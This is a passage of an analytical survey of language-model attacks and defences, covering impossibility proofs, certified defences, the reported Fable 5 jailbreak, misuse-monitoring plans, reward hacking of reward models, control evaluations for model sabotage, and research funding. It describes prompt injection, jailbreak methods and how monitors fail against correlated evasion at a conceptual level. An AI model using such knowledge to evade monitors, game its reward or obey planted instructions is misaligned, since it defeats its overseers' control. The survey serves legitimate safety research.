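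This proof does not cover filters on the model's answers, because the answer to a disguised request may be plainly harmful. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for such filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies only when the harm is hard to recognise, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the theorem's proof constructs the standard of harm together with the model. The theorem may matter for a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, but it matters much less for plainly written bomb instructions, which a filter can recognise.

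Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot separate a system's intelligence from its judgement, and that filters outside the model will not make it safe. Their proofs support this for filters that treat the model as a black box. Anthropic's newest classifiers start with a probe that reads the model's activations, so they fall outside the theorem. Existing filters also do better than the theorem might suggest. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, found that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested could be detected by at least one filter. This is compatible with the theorem, which implies only that some undetectable attack exists.

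### Impossibility proofs from 2026

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. The paper proves that this defence cannot make every output safe if similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts pass through unchanged, and the space of prompts has no gaps. For example, prompts could be points on a line from 0 to 1, where a prompt's position measures its harm and only values below 0.5 are safe. The defence leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 in place, so it must also leave 0.5 in place, which is unsafe.

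The prompt at 0.5 is only borderline. To prove that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must assume that harm rises steeply near the limit compared with how much rewriting can reduce it. The proof also doesn't apply to a defence that refuses some prompts outright, because its output can change abruptly between similar prompts. Their introduction gives input classifiers as an example of the defences the proof covers, but their list of exclusions includes classifiers that reject prompts, along with safety training, output filters and combinations of defences.

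Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which suits text better. In this version, a complete defence must give some different prompts the same rewrite. This is hardly a problem, since a developer may be happy to treat all requests for explosives alike. Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, software that can verify each logical step but not whether the assumptions describe a real product.

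Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn to prompt injection. They require that an agent's decisions, such as whether to call a tool, stay the same when untrusted text changes its form but not its meaning. They argue that no mechanism inside an ordinary model can guarantee this, partly because the model cannot perfectly tell where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from the model's internal states is

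error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical ranges of states and 1 if the ranges never overlap. At 0.98, even a perfect detector errs 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for text that causes those errors.

Instructions and data share individual words, such as "the". In later layers, the model has combined each word with its context, so training might in principle separate instructions from data there. Pant and colleagues assume that it doesn't, which a defender would dispute. Their requirement is also weaker than security against prompt injection. Adding a plain order to forward the inbox changes a document's meaning, so a model could meet the requirement and still obey the order, as long as it obeyed the order however the attacker encoded it.

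*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes an informal argument that applies to whole systems. Suppose an email from a supplier gives new bank details, and the agent cannot check whether it is genuine or forged. If the message looks the same in both cases, a fixed policy must accept both or reject both, so it will either pay a thief or block a legitimate payment. Better safety training cannot help when the cases look identical. Whether such cases exist depends on what the agent can verify, and a call to the supplier's known telephone number could settle this one.

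### Certificates for images

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated set can succeed. A popular one for image classifiers is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely affects the range of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, no change smaller than

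R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over a small photograph's 150,000 inputs, each one moves by less than half a step on the 255-step scale. More noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius, because it also makes the pictures harder to classify. If doubling σ to 1 reduces p to 0.7, the radius falls to 0.52. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

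### Certificates for text

Text has no natural measure of a small change, but a defender can certify a defence against attacks that add a limited number of tokens. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, do this with a procedure called erase-and-check. To protect against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

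If an attacker adds a suffix of at most 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the 21 versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. If the filter detects that request on its own, erase-and-check must block the attack, whatever the suffix contains. The filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests is therefore also the certified detection rate under attack. This rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a smaller specialised classifier, which Kumar and colleagues tested on 120 requests.

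Every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts at random, 21 independent checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. In practice, erase-and-check with Llama 2 blocked about 3%, probably because the shortened versions of a prompt are so similar that the checks aren't independent.

The number of checks grows quickly when the attacker can add tokens elsewhere in the prompt:

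| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check if the prompt received has 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

For scattered additions, the software has to try every possible set of up to 20 tokens. Even with the small classifier, Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens.

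The guarantee does not cover rewording. If an attacker rewrites a request for explosives as a scene from a play, deleting parts of the prompt cannot recover the plain request, so the filter may miss it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) identifies a similar limit in SmoothLLM, which adapts randomised smoothing to prompts by altering random characters. SmoothLLM's certificate holds only if the attack is in a suffix that a limited number of character edits would disable.

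The paper also examines monitors that add up evidence of an attack over time and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. One such monitor provably detects attacks as quickly as possible for a given limit on false alarms, provided the total tends to fall during harmless use and rise once an attack begins. An attacker who escalates through harmless-looking messages may keep the total from rising.

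*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a certificate against a limited number of changed tokens, which covers some substitutions as well as additions. The method removes random parts from many copies of a prompt and combines the results. In a simple version, each copy keeps 20 of 100 tokens and the results are put to a vote. If the attacker has changed three tokens, about 51% of the copies contain none of them. If the attacker has changed ten, fewer than 10% do, which is too few to decide the vote. A full paraphrase may change nearly every token, which would put it outside the certificate. Cheng and colleagues report that their method cut the success of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, but that figure describes only the attacks they ran and does not extend the certificate to others.

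### Guarantees about actions

Developers can also prove limits on what an agent does instead of what it reads or writes. Suppose software outside the model holds a set A of permitted actions and carries out a tool call only if it belongs to A. Then, whatever the model has read and whatever it outputs,

actions taken ⊆ A

This guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's wording, skill or computing power. If A allows payments of up to £50 a day to three named suppliers, an attacker with complete control of the model can waste up to £50 a day with those suppliers but cannot send money anywhere else. CaMeL offers such guarantees with more detailed policies. Pant and colleagues exempt such external controls from their theorem.

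They compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker makes a computer run data as program code. Engineers took about three decades to contain those attacks, partly by building processors that do not run anything in memory reserved for data. External controls on agents follow the same principle, because they work even when an attack on the component they surround succeeds.

Like CaMeL's, these guarantees depend on correct software and a sensible policy. They don't prevent a misleading summary, and a list of approved suppliers can't establish whether new bank details are genuine. The guarantees also do little against jailbreaks, where the text itself is the harm, because no developer could list every sentence a chatbot may write.

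For jailbreaks, a more useful theorem would set a minimum on the effort an attack requires. Cryptographers only need to show that breaking a cipher would take more computing power than anyone has, and even those arguments usually rest on unproved assumptions. Wolf and colleagues' formula gives a prompt length at which an attack is guaranteed to work, but a much shorter prompt might also succeed. A defender needs a length below which every attack fails, and none of these theorems provides one for a real chatbot.

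## Is vulnerability to attack a basic safety problem?

Attackers with enough time and skill can get past most of the defences described so far, but that alone doesn't make vulnerability a safety problem. If the worst a jailbroken chatbot could do was swear at its user, the developer would have a defective product and little else to worry about. Vulnerability is a basic safety problem only if nobody can judge a powerful model safe to release without knowing how well its safeguards withstand attack. The argument that this is so has three premises and a conclusion:

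1. Developers rely on safeguards to make a model's dangerous capabilities acceptable.
2. People who search hard enough defeat many of these safeguards.
3. The harm from a defeat grows with what the model can do.
4. So resistance to attack bears directly on whether capable models are safe.

Suppose N people seriously try to misuse a model, each has probability p of getting past the safeguards, and each success does harm H. Then

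expected harm = N × p × H

If a new model makes H ten times larger, the developer must make N × p ten times smaller to keep the risk the same. Training the model to resist attacks lowers p. Monitoring and identity checks also lower p, and may lower N by deterring attempts. The argument therefore doesn't establish how much of the resistance has to come from the model itself.

Researchers treated robustness as a safety problem before ChatGPT was released. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed it as one of four main problems, along with monitoring, alignment and the wider systems around a model. For example, they wrote that a neural network that detects intruders or malicious software is useless if adversaries learn to evade it. They also expected people to use models for cyberattacks and weapons research, and to prefer new methods of misuse because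 familiar ones are easier to catch.

### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that block dangerous or ambiguous cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic claims Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards therefore kept that ability from the public.

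The release was on 9 June, and on 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), a CNN article, reports that the government acted after Amazon found what it described as a jailbreak of Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed that his department had spent two weeks analysing the model with the company.

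The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Gold, the government's view was that it gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers only got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

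The episode supports the premise that companies and governments rely on safeguards. It also affected other companies. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. Anthropic objected, in a statement quoted by ITPro, that almost all new releases would halt if the government made every company recall models over a narrow jailbreak.

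The episode provides no evidence that a jailbreak caused harm. In the longer text of its statement, published in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic says it had received no report of a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Other evidence of misuse is also limited. Criminals have planted instructions for AI agents on websites, but the cases described earlier include no confirmed victim. The premise about harm therefore rests mainly on what models can do and how cautiously their developers release them. This premise is less certain for cyberattacks than for weapons, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws.

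### Managing misuse without a robust model

One serious objection to the argument applies even if models may remain easy to jailbreak. It comes from *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. They wrote it when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, in reply to Aidan O'Gara, who had argued that misuse could be catastrophic, that models did not reliably refuse to help, and that a decade of work on adversarial images gave little hope of a quick solution. O'Gara wanted more research on robustness as one of several layers of protection.

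Greenblatt and Shlegeris reply that a company can prevent catastrophic misuse of its hosted models without making any single model much more robust. They assume that a small group trying to build a biological weapon would need many hours of expert advice, and so at least hundreds of queries. Under their plan, the company removes dangerous biology from its main model's training data and offers a separate biology model to customers who prove their identity. Several different models monitor the conversations. Some receive only the question or only the answer, and others receive a paraphrase. Human experts read the exchanges that look most suspicious. The company permanently bans anyone it catches seeking a weapon or attempting a jailbreak, and refers suspected terrorists to the FBI.

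An attacker has to escape notice on every query, while the company needs to catch them only once. If the monitor catches each dangerous query with probability q, and the attacker needs n of them, then

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example, the monitor catches only 5% of dangerous queries and the attacker needs 100:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Even this weak monitor would catch half of all such attackers by their fourteenth query. The example assumes that people can review the most suspicious 0.1% of traffic. If a million queries included 100 dangerous ones, the reviewers would read about 1,000 exchanges, of which about five would be dangerous. They would have to recognise at least one of those five.

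This is the same formula that makes repeated jailbreak attempts so effective, except that here repetition helps the defender. It also depends on the same assumption of independence. An attacker who has found a way of writing that none of the monitors recognises may never be caught, however many queries they send. Suppose 20% of attackers have such a method, and the monitor catches 5% of everyone else's dangerous queries. Then

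P(caught) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) ≈ 80%

| Dangerous queries needed | Caught if every query is independent | Caught if 20% of attackers always evade the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 40% | 32% |
| 30 | 79% | 63% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 80% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The lower average detection rate explains very little of this fall. The monitor now catches 4% of dangerous queries instead of 5%. If every dangerous query had an independent 4% chance of being caught, whoever sent it, the monitor would still stop 98.3% of attackers who needed 100 queries. It stops only 80% because it misses every query from one group, so requiring more queries does not help stop that group.

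The table also shows how much depends on the number of queries needed. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that a model might be dangerous after only 1 to 30 queries if it occasionally gave exceptionally good advice. They doubt this would help a terrorist much, but say it might be a crux of the disagreement.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris also consider the possibility that more than 200 people might try. If queries are independent and the company has a 99.4% chance of catching each person, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 200 succeeds. If instead 20% of attackers have a method that always works, five attackers give about the same chance. They propose that the company shut down the service or strengthen its monitoring once more than three FBI investigations are open. That would help, because catching some attackers would alert the company to the rest, but somebody with a reliable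 method could finish before the company was alerted.

### How realistic the monitoring plan is

Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect few attackers to have such a method, because an attacker would have to fool several different monitors at once, with little chance to learn by trial and error before being banned. Hendrycks and colleagues' point about novel strategies weighs against this, as do universal jailbreaks, which by definition work on most requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute reportedly found jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 that kept working through long tasks, which is the kind of dependence that would weaken the plan. But testers can usually keep trying after they fail, so their success does not show that a criminal with one identity and no room for mistakes would do as well.

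An attacker could also practise on open-weight models before approaching the real service. Greenblatt and Shlegeris allow for this in their proposed test of the plan, in which teams of biologists and language-model experts could rehearse on a mock-up before trying to get through about 50 varied dangerous queries without being caught. This would be much more informative than counting how often a model refuses, because it would measure the whole system, including the bans.

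O'Gara accepted much of the plan but pointed out that it still uses automated monitors, which cost more or work less well if attackers can fool them. He estimated what it would cost to have people read every query instead. If a subscriber sends 300 queries a month and each takes 15 seconds to check, a reviewer would spend 1.25 hours on them. At $10 an hour, that is $12.50 out of a $20 subscription. Automated screening is therefore hard to avoid, and it has to work on text written to fool it. O'Gara thought Claude 2 could probably catch 5% of dangerous queries with few false alarms, but he noted that nobody had publicly built or tested the full system.

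Under this plan, a company therefore needs less robustness, but it still needs some. No single monitor has to be very good, but the monitors must not all fail on the same attack. Greenblatt and Shlegeris say that more robust models would help considerably. Anthropic's approach to Fable 5 resembles theirs in some respects. The company aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or hard to find, watches for successful attacks, and keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate those attacks.

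Greenblatt and Shlegeris treat cybercrime separately because a company probably cannot remove hacking skills from its main model. They assume that models would mostly make existing criminals' work cheaper, so limiting criminals to fewer than about 100,000 queries might be enough to keep damage below $100 million. That assumption looks weaker now, because if Mythos 5 is as capable as Anthropic claims, a few successful sessions could give an ordinary criminal abilities they could not have hired anyone to provide. But a monitor would still check every step of those sessions, and a long attack gives it many chances to detect something wrong.

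### Attacks as a test of training

Even if monitoring prevented all misuse, jailbreaks would still be evidence of how well developers can train rules into a model. If a developer has worked hard to train a model not to help build bombs, and attacks still get it to help, the developer has reason to doubt that similar training has reliably taught the model never to sabotage the developer's work. The rule against sabotage is also harder to test, because a model might break it only in rare circumstances.

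Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, used this reasoning in a call for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes exercises in which one team tries to make a system follow a rule very reliably and another looks for cases where the system breaks it. Open Philanthropy considers such testing necessary to ensure a low probability of catastrophic failure. Random testing would usually miss such rare failures.

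Some attacks are more informative than others. The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), focuses mainly on "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues a goal that its developer tried to forbid. An agent that works through several obstacles to complete a forbidden task shows that it can do harm and that training did not stop it. Booking the wrong flight after misreading a page is a mistake, which better models will probably make less often. The guide puts less emphasis on whether a model follows rules given in its prompt, which is what most research on prompt injection examines.

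A successful jailbreak shows that a rule does not hold for every input, but the model might never break the rule without an attacker. Some jailbreaks also work by disguising a request, and if the model does not recognise the danger, the jailbreak has not tested its commitment to the rule. Jailbreaks are stronger evidence of a basic safety problem when the model represents a request as harmful and complies anyway, as Zhao and colleagues found with some jailbreaks of open-weight models.

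### When the evaluator is the target

Developers also face a kind of attack that involves no human attacker. During training, a network called a reward model scores the language model's answers. Training the language model to earn higher scores amounts to searching for whatever the reward model rates highly, much as an attacker searches for whatever gets past a filter.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of this method, distinguishes the true value of an answer y to a request x, written u(x, y), from the reward model's estimate, r̂(x, y). Training tries to

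maximise over π: the average of r̂(x, y), with answers y drawn from π

where π is the language model's way of answering. The developer actually wants a high average of u. Let e be the reward model's error, so that r̂ = u + e. A search for high scores will find good answers, but it will also find answers that the reward model overrates. If u and e are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain from picking high-scoring answers is error on average.

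True quality still rises in that simple case, but at half the apparent rate. It can level off or fall if the reward model makes larger errors on answers unlike those it learned from, because training moves the language model towards such answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. A reward model can therefore fit its original data well but measure quality poorly once a language model has been trained against it.

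In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) show that a good evaluator can fail badly. They attacked the reward model ranked first on a public benchmark, using only the scores it returned. They trained a second language model to write answers that would score higher after software converted them into meaningless text. They then tested the trained model on 100 requests, with eight attempts at each.

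| Text given to the reward model | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | Not applicable |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish found with the first conversion method | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish found with the second conversion method | 43.78 | 100% |

The search found particular patterns that the reward model greatly overrated, as searches for adversarial images do with classifiers. The low score for random tokens shows that the model does not give gibberish high scores in general.

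Ordinary training is unlikely to produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues deliberately moved the search outside normal language and switched off the penalty that developers commonly use to keep a model close to its starting point. A developer would also notice gibberish immediately. Subtler errors are more worrying, such as answers that earn high scores by being long, flattering or persuasive but wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found such biases.

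Developers can reduce the problem. Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that much of the damage occurs when an error in the reward model makes a bad answer look better than average, so that training encourages it. For each answer, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would reverse this judgement, and give less weight to answers for which this change is small. Their method did better than the alternatives in most comparisons on two benchmarks, but did not eliminate reward hacking.

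*EvoRS* (2026), a paper on reward systems that change during training, argues that researchers must test evaluators on the answers a model produces during training, because accuracy on a fixed set is not enough. Researchers learned the same lesson about published defences from adaptive attacks. Reward models are therefore a reason to study attacks regardless of how many criminals use a company's service or whether monitoring can stop them. This reason is weaker where the developer can check results directly, for instance by running a program, though those checks may also have loopholes.

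### Is the information available anyway?

A jailbreak does little harm if it produces only what a search engine or another model would readily provide. Anthropic defended Fable 5 on these grounds, and if its tests were accurate, the defence was a good one for that jailbreak. O'Gara likewise conceded that models at the time might be no more useful to a bioterrorist than textbooks.

The objection becomes weaker as models surpass what is freely available. Anthropic would have had little reason to restrict Mythos 5 if every other model could do the same things. Public facts can also be hard to use. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry that a model could act as a patient expert who helps an amateur past each obstacle, which a library cannot do. It is therefore best to apply the objection to one jailbreak at a time, comparing what the attacker gains with what they could already do.

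### Do open weights make safeguards pointless?

Anyone with an open-weight model can remove its refusals by further training or by editing its weights. If a downloadable model has the same dangerous ability as a hosted one, a sensible attacker will download it to avoid the monitors. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that their plan does not address this. In the comments on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, the essay's version on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that preventing misuse would then require preventing the release of such models. Greenblatt agreed that this was his hope. The reader also raised a harder problem, asking what would happen once training became cheap enough for wealthy individuals to build dangerous models themselves.

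The objection limits how long safeguards on hosted models can help. If open-weight models reach a given ability a year after hosted ones, safeguards give hospitals, software companies and governments a year to prepare. That year could be valuable if they use it.

The objection mainly affects the argument from jailbreaks and misuse. Prompt injection is different because a company whose assistant reads strangers' email needs it to resist planted instructions, regardless of which other models exist. An open-weight model can help a criminal write attacks, but downloading it doesn't give them access to the company's inbox. The availability of open-weight models also doesn't make reward models more reliable.

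### Is good engineering enough?

FAR.AI's search cheaply found universal jailbreaks for two companies' models but found none for the models of two others, so existing methods clearly make a large difference when companies invest in them. One could conclude that the remaining problem is effort, and that companies with weaker defenses should copy those with stronger ones. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also thought it plausible that the first really dangerous models would be much more robust than the models that existed when they wrote.

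This is a good objection to the claim that developers can do nothing until researchers solve robustness in general. The best safeguards may already be adequate against casual attackers. But Anthropic, whose model was one of the two that survived the search, says that full robustness is probably impossible for any model, and it expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It also deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A better understanding of attacks might allow the same protection with fewer refusals.

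Even with good engineering, a company also cannot know how much protection it has. If experts find no universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of trying, the company learns that finding one is difficult for those experts, but not how difficult it will be for next year's attackers, who may have better models to search with.

### Security and safety

The most important objection for deciding what to study is that attacks are a security problem, while the greater danger comes from models that misbehave when nobody is attacking them. In its guide, Open Philanthropy used "security" for whether an adversary can make a model break its developer's rules and "safety" for violations that occur when nobody is trying to cause them, and it was more interested in safety. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought that, for most people, research on preventing misuse of hosted models was less valuable than research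 on preventing AI systems from taking over. Even O'Gara did not think robustness should make up more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work.

If misalignment is the larger danger, a perfect defence against jailbreaks would leave most of the risk in place, because a model with harmful goals of its own can cause harm without a clever prompt. Some research on attacks, such as collecting more prompts that make a chatbot rude, would also contribute little.

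But the two subjects share many methods. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested investigating whether training systems to withstand the worst an adversary can do might also help them handle rare accidents. Open Philanthropy was eager to fund work on jailbreaks and backdoors despite its preference for safety, partly because researchers can deliberately plant a backdoor to test whether they can detect and correct a model that misbehaves only in certain situations. It also wanted ways to make individual models more robust, because human adversaries or the models themselves might learn to evade monitors.

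Monitoring a model for sabotage has the same structure as Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan for bioterrorists. In a control evaluation, one team has a model attempt hidden sabotage, and another team tries to use the model's work safely or catch the sabotage. Open Philanthropy notes that defending against sabotage is usually easier than stopping jailbreaks, because the saboteur must succeed before it is caught. The calculation again depends on whether the monitor's failures are independent. Copies of one model would tend to share any method of evading the monitor, so 100 opportunities to catch them might be little better than one.

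## Should outside funders pay for fundamental research on attacks?

Supporters of outside funding for research on attacks have to show that valuable work would go undone if only the companies selling language models paid for it, and that foundations and governments could get that work done. Evidence that the models are easy to attack is not enough, because a serious problem does not always need outside money. Card fraud, for example, costs banks a great deal, but charities have little reason to fund research on it because the banks bear the losses and can pay for the research themselves.

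### Why companies might do too little

Economists call knowledge a public good when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and its producer cannot easily shut others out. A published explanation of why safety training gives way fits this description. Suppose it would cost $5 million to find, and would be worth $2 million to each of five AI companies and another $10 million to the public. It is worth four times its cost, yet any company that paid for it alone would lose $3 million. If C is the cost, V the total value and sᵢ the share that company i captures, then company i has a reason to pay only when

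sᵢ × V > C

while society gains whenever V > C.

The companies in this example could still solve the problem by splitting the cost, since together they would gain $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI tried this in late 2023, when they and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 new grants worth more than $5 million in total and says the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks. The fund is small for four companies of this size, and it is moving away from open-ended questions, as the public-good argument would predict.

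A company also has more reason to fix its own product than to explain a weakness that every product shares. After the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, Anthropic trained a classifier to block that technique. That was right for its customers, but it did not explain why such techniques work. Still, companies do some basic research. Anthropic took part in the study that planted backdoors with 250 documents, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write *The Attacker Moves Second*. The argument therefore shows at most that companies do too little of this research, and doesn't establish how large the shortfall is.

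OpenAI makes part of the case for outside funding in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million grant to outside researchers. It argues that AI laboratories have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry, and that outside work matters most if today's dominant methods don't scale, because outside researchers are less likely to have committed to those methods. OpenAI benefits from looking generous, but it gains nothing obvious from conceding that others may do some of this research better.

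Independent researchers can also publish results that a company would prefer to keep quiet. In *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Purdue University computer scientist Saurabh Bagchi considers this the main advantage of universities. He argues that companies often forbid their staff to look for vulnerabilities in the products that make them money, and mentions that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind in March 2025. But Carlini went to Anthropic, another AI company, so his move is weak evidence for universities. Bagchi also overstates the contrast, since Google DeepMind staff helped break Model Armor, a Google product, in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

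FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models is a better example. Google would have been unlikely to publish a finding that its own model was far easier to jailbreak than two rivals' models, and few people would have trusted it from either rival. FAR.AI depends on outside money, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that it received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, chiefly from foundations. It isn't wholly independent of the industry, because it also has one of the 11 new grants from the AI Safety Fund, whose contributors include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did best in FAR.AI's tests, but Google's did badly, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism towards contributors.

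The last premise is that basic questions outlast products. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection on Bing Chat in 2023. Microsoft has since dropped that name and replaced the model behind it, but nobody has found a way to make a model reliably separate instructions from data. A company that releases a new model every few months may find it hard to keep people on a question like that for five years. Universities can do so more easily if someone funds the work.

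### Who pays now

Government agencies paid for this kind of work before ChatGPT existed. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced its GARD programme in 2019 to seek defences that worked against many kinds of attack, mostly on systems that process images. IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, began TrojAI at about the same time to detect backdoors in trained networks.

Open Philanthropy also started small, with a $100,000 gift to Stanford University for machine learning security research by Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramèr. It considered research on models' worst-case performance a promising way to ensure that they do the right thing in general. Tramèr later co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* and the paper by Rando and colleagues on why these problems are getting harder. He might have done so without the gift, but it was a cheap way to support someone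 who went on to do important work in the field.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy made a much larger offer, expecting to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical safety research. It grouped five of these areas under adversarial machine learning and marked four of them as favourites. An even split across all 21 would have given those five about $9.5 million, but the call did not set budgets for individual areas.

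The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving later that year, as it began to direct more money from other donors. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. These totals don't show how much went to research on attacks. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* describes one grant that certainly funds such research. Li and Gal are working with Stephen Casper on ways to restrict latent adversarial training to internal states that a real input could produce.

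The British government funds research on attacks through its AI Security Institute. The institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund for research on problems that include attempts to bypass safeguards, and SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* puts the fund at £5 million. The institute also runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists governments, companies and philanthropies among the backers. DSIT, the institute's parent department, plans to give it a still larger sum, £60 million a year until 2029/30, to cover all of its work.

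Other governments make smaller grants. *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a grant from the US National Science Foundation to Indiana University. The researchers will find out which open models scientists use most, identify their weaknesses, and build tools that suggest safer alternatives or generate patches. TU Darmstadt's *Athene SecLLM* describes a German project on prompt injection, backdoors and leaks of private data.

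Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million in 27 grants for foundational safety research in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Some AI companies offer computing credits instead of cash, as in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). Others fund fellowships; Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fellows receive money, mentoring and computing power, and usually publish their findings.

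| Source of money | Amount and date | Purpose | Share spent on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, call for proposals | About $40 million, 2025 | 21 areas of technical safety | Unknown; five areas concern attacks |
| Coefficient Giving, all grants in this field | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Unknown |
| Coefficient Giving, grant to the University of Oxford | $371,000, March 2026 to July 2027 | Latent adversarial training | All |
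| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | £5 million, from March 2025 | Misuse, safeguards, human oversight and critical industries | Unknown |
| AI Security Institute and partners, Alignment Project | £27 million, from July 2025 | Alignment, in fields from economics to learning theory | Unknown |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million, 2025 | Foundational safety research | Unknown |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, from late 2023 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, agents and other safety topics | A minority of the 11 new grants, judging by their titles |
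| US National Science Foundation | $1.18 million, 2026 | Weaknesses in open models that scientists use | Most |
| German federal and Hessen governments | No figure given, 2024 to 2027 | Prompt injection, backdoors and data leaks | All |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits per project, from August 2026 | Safety of open-weight models | Unknown |
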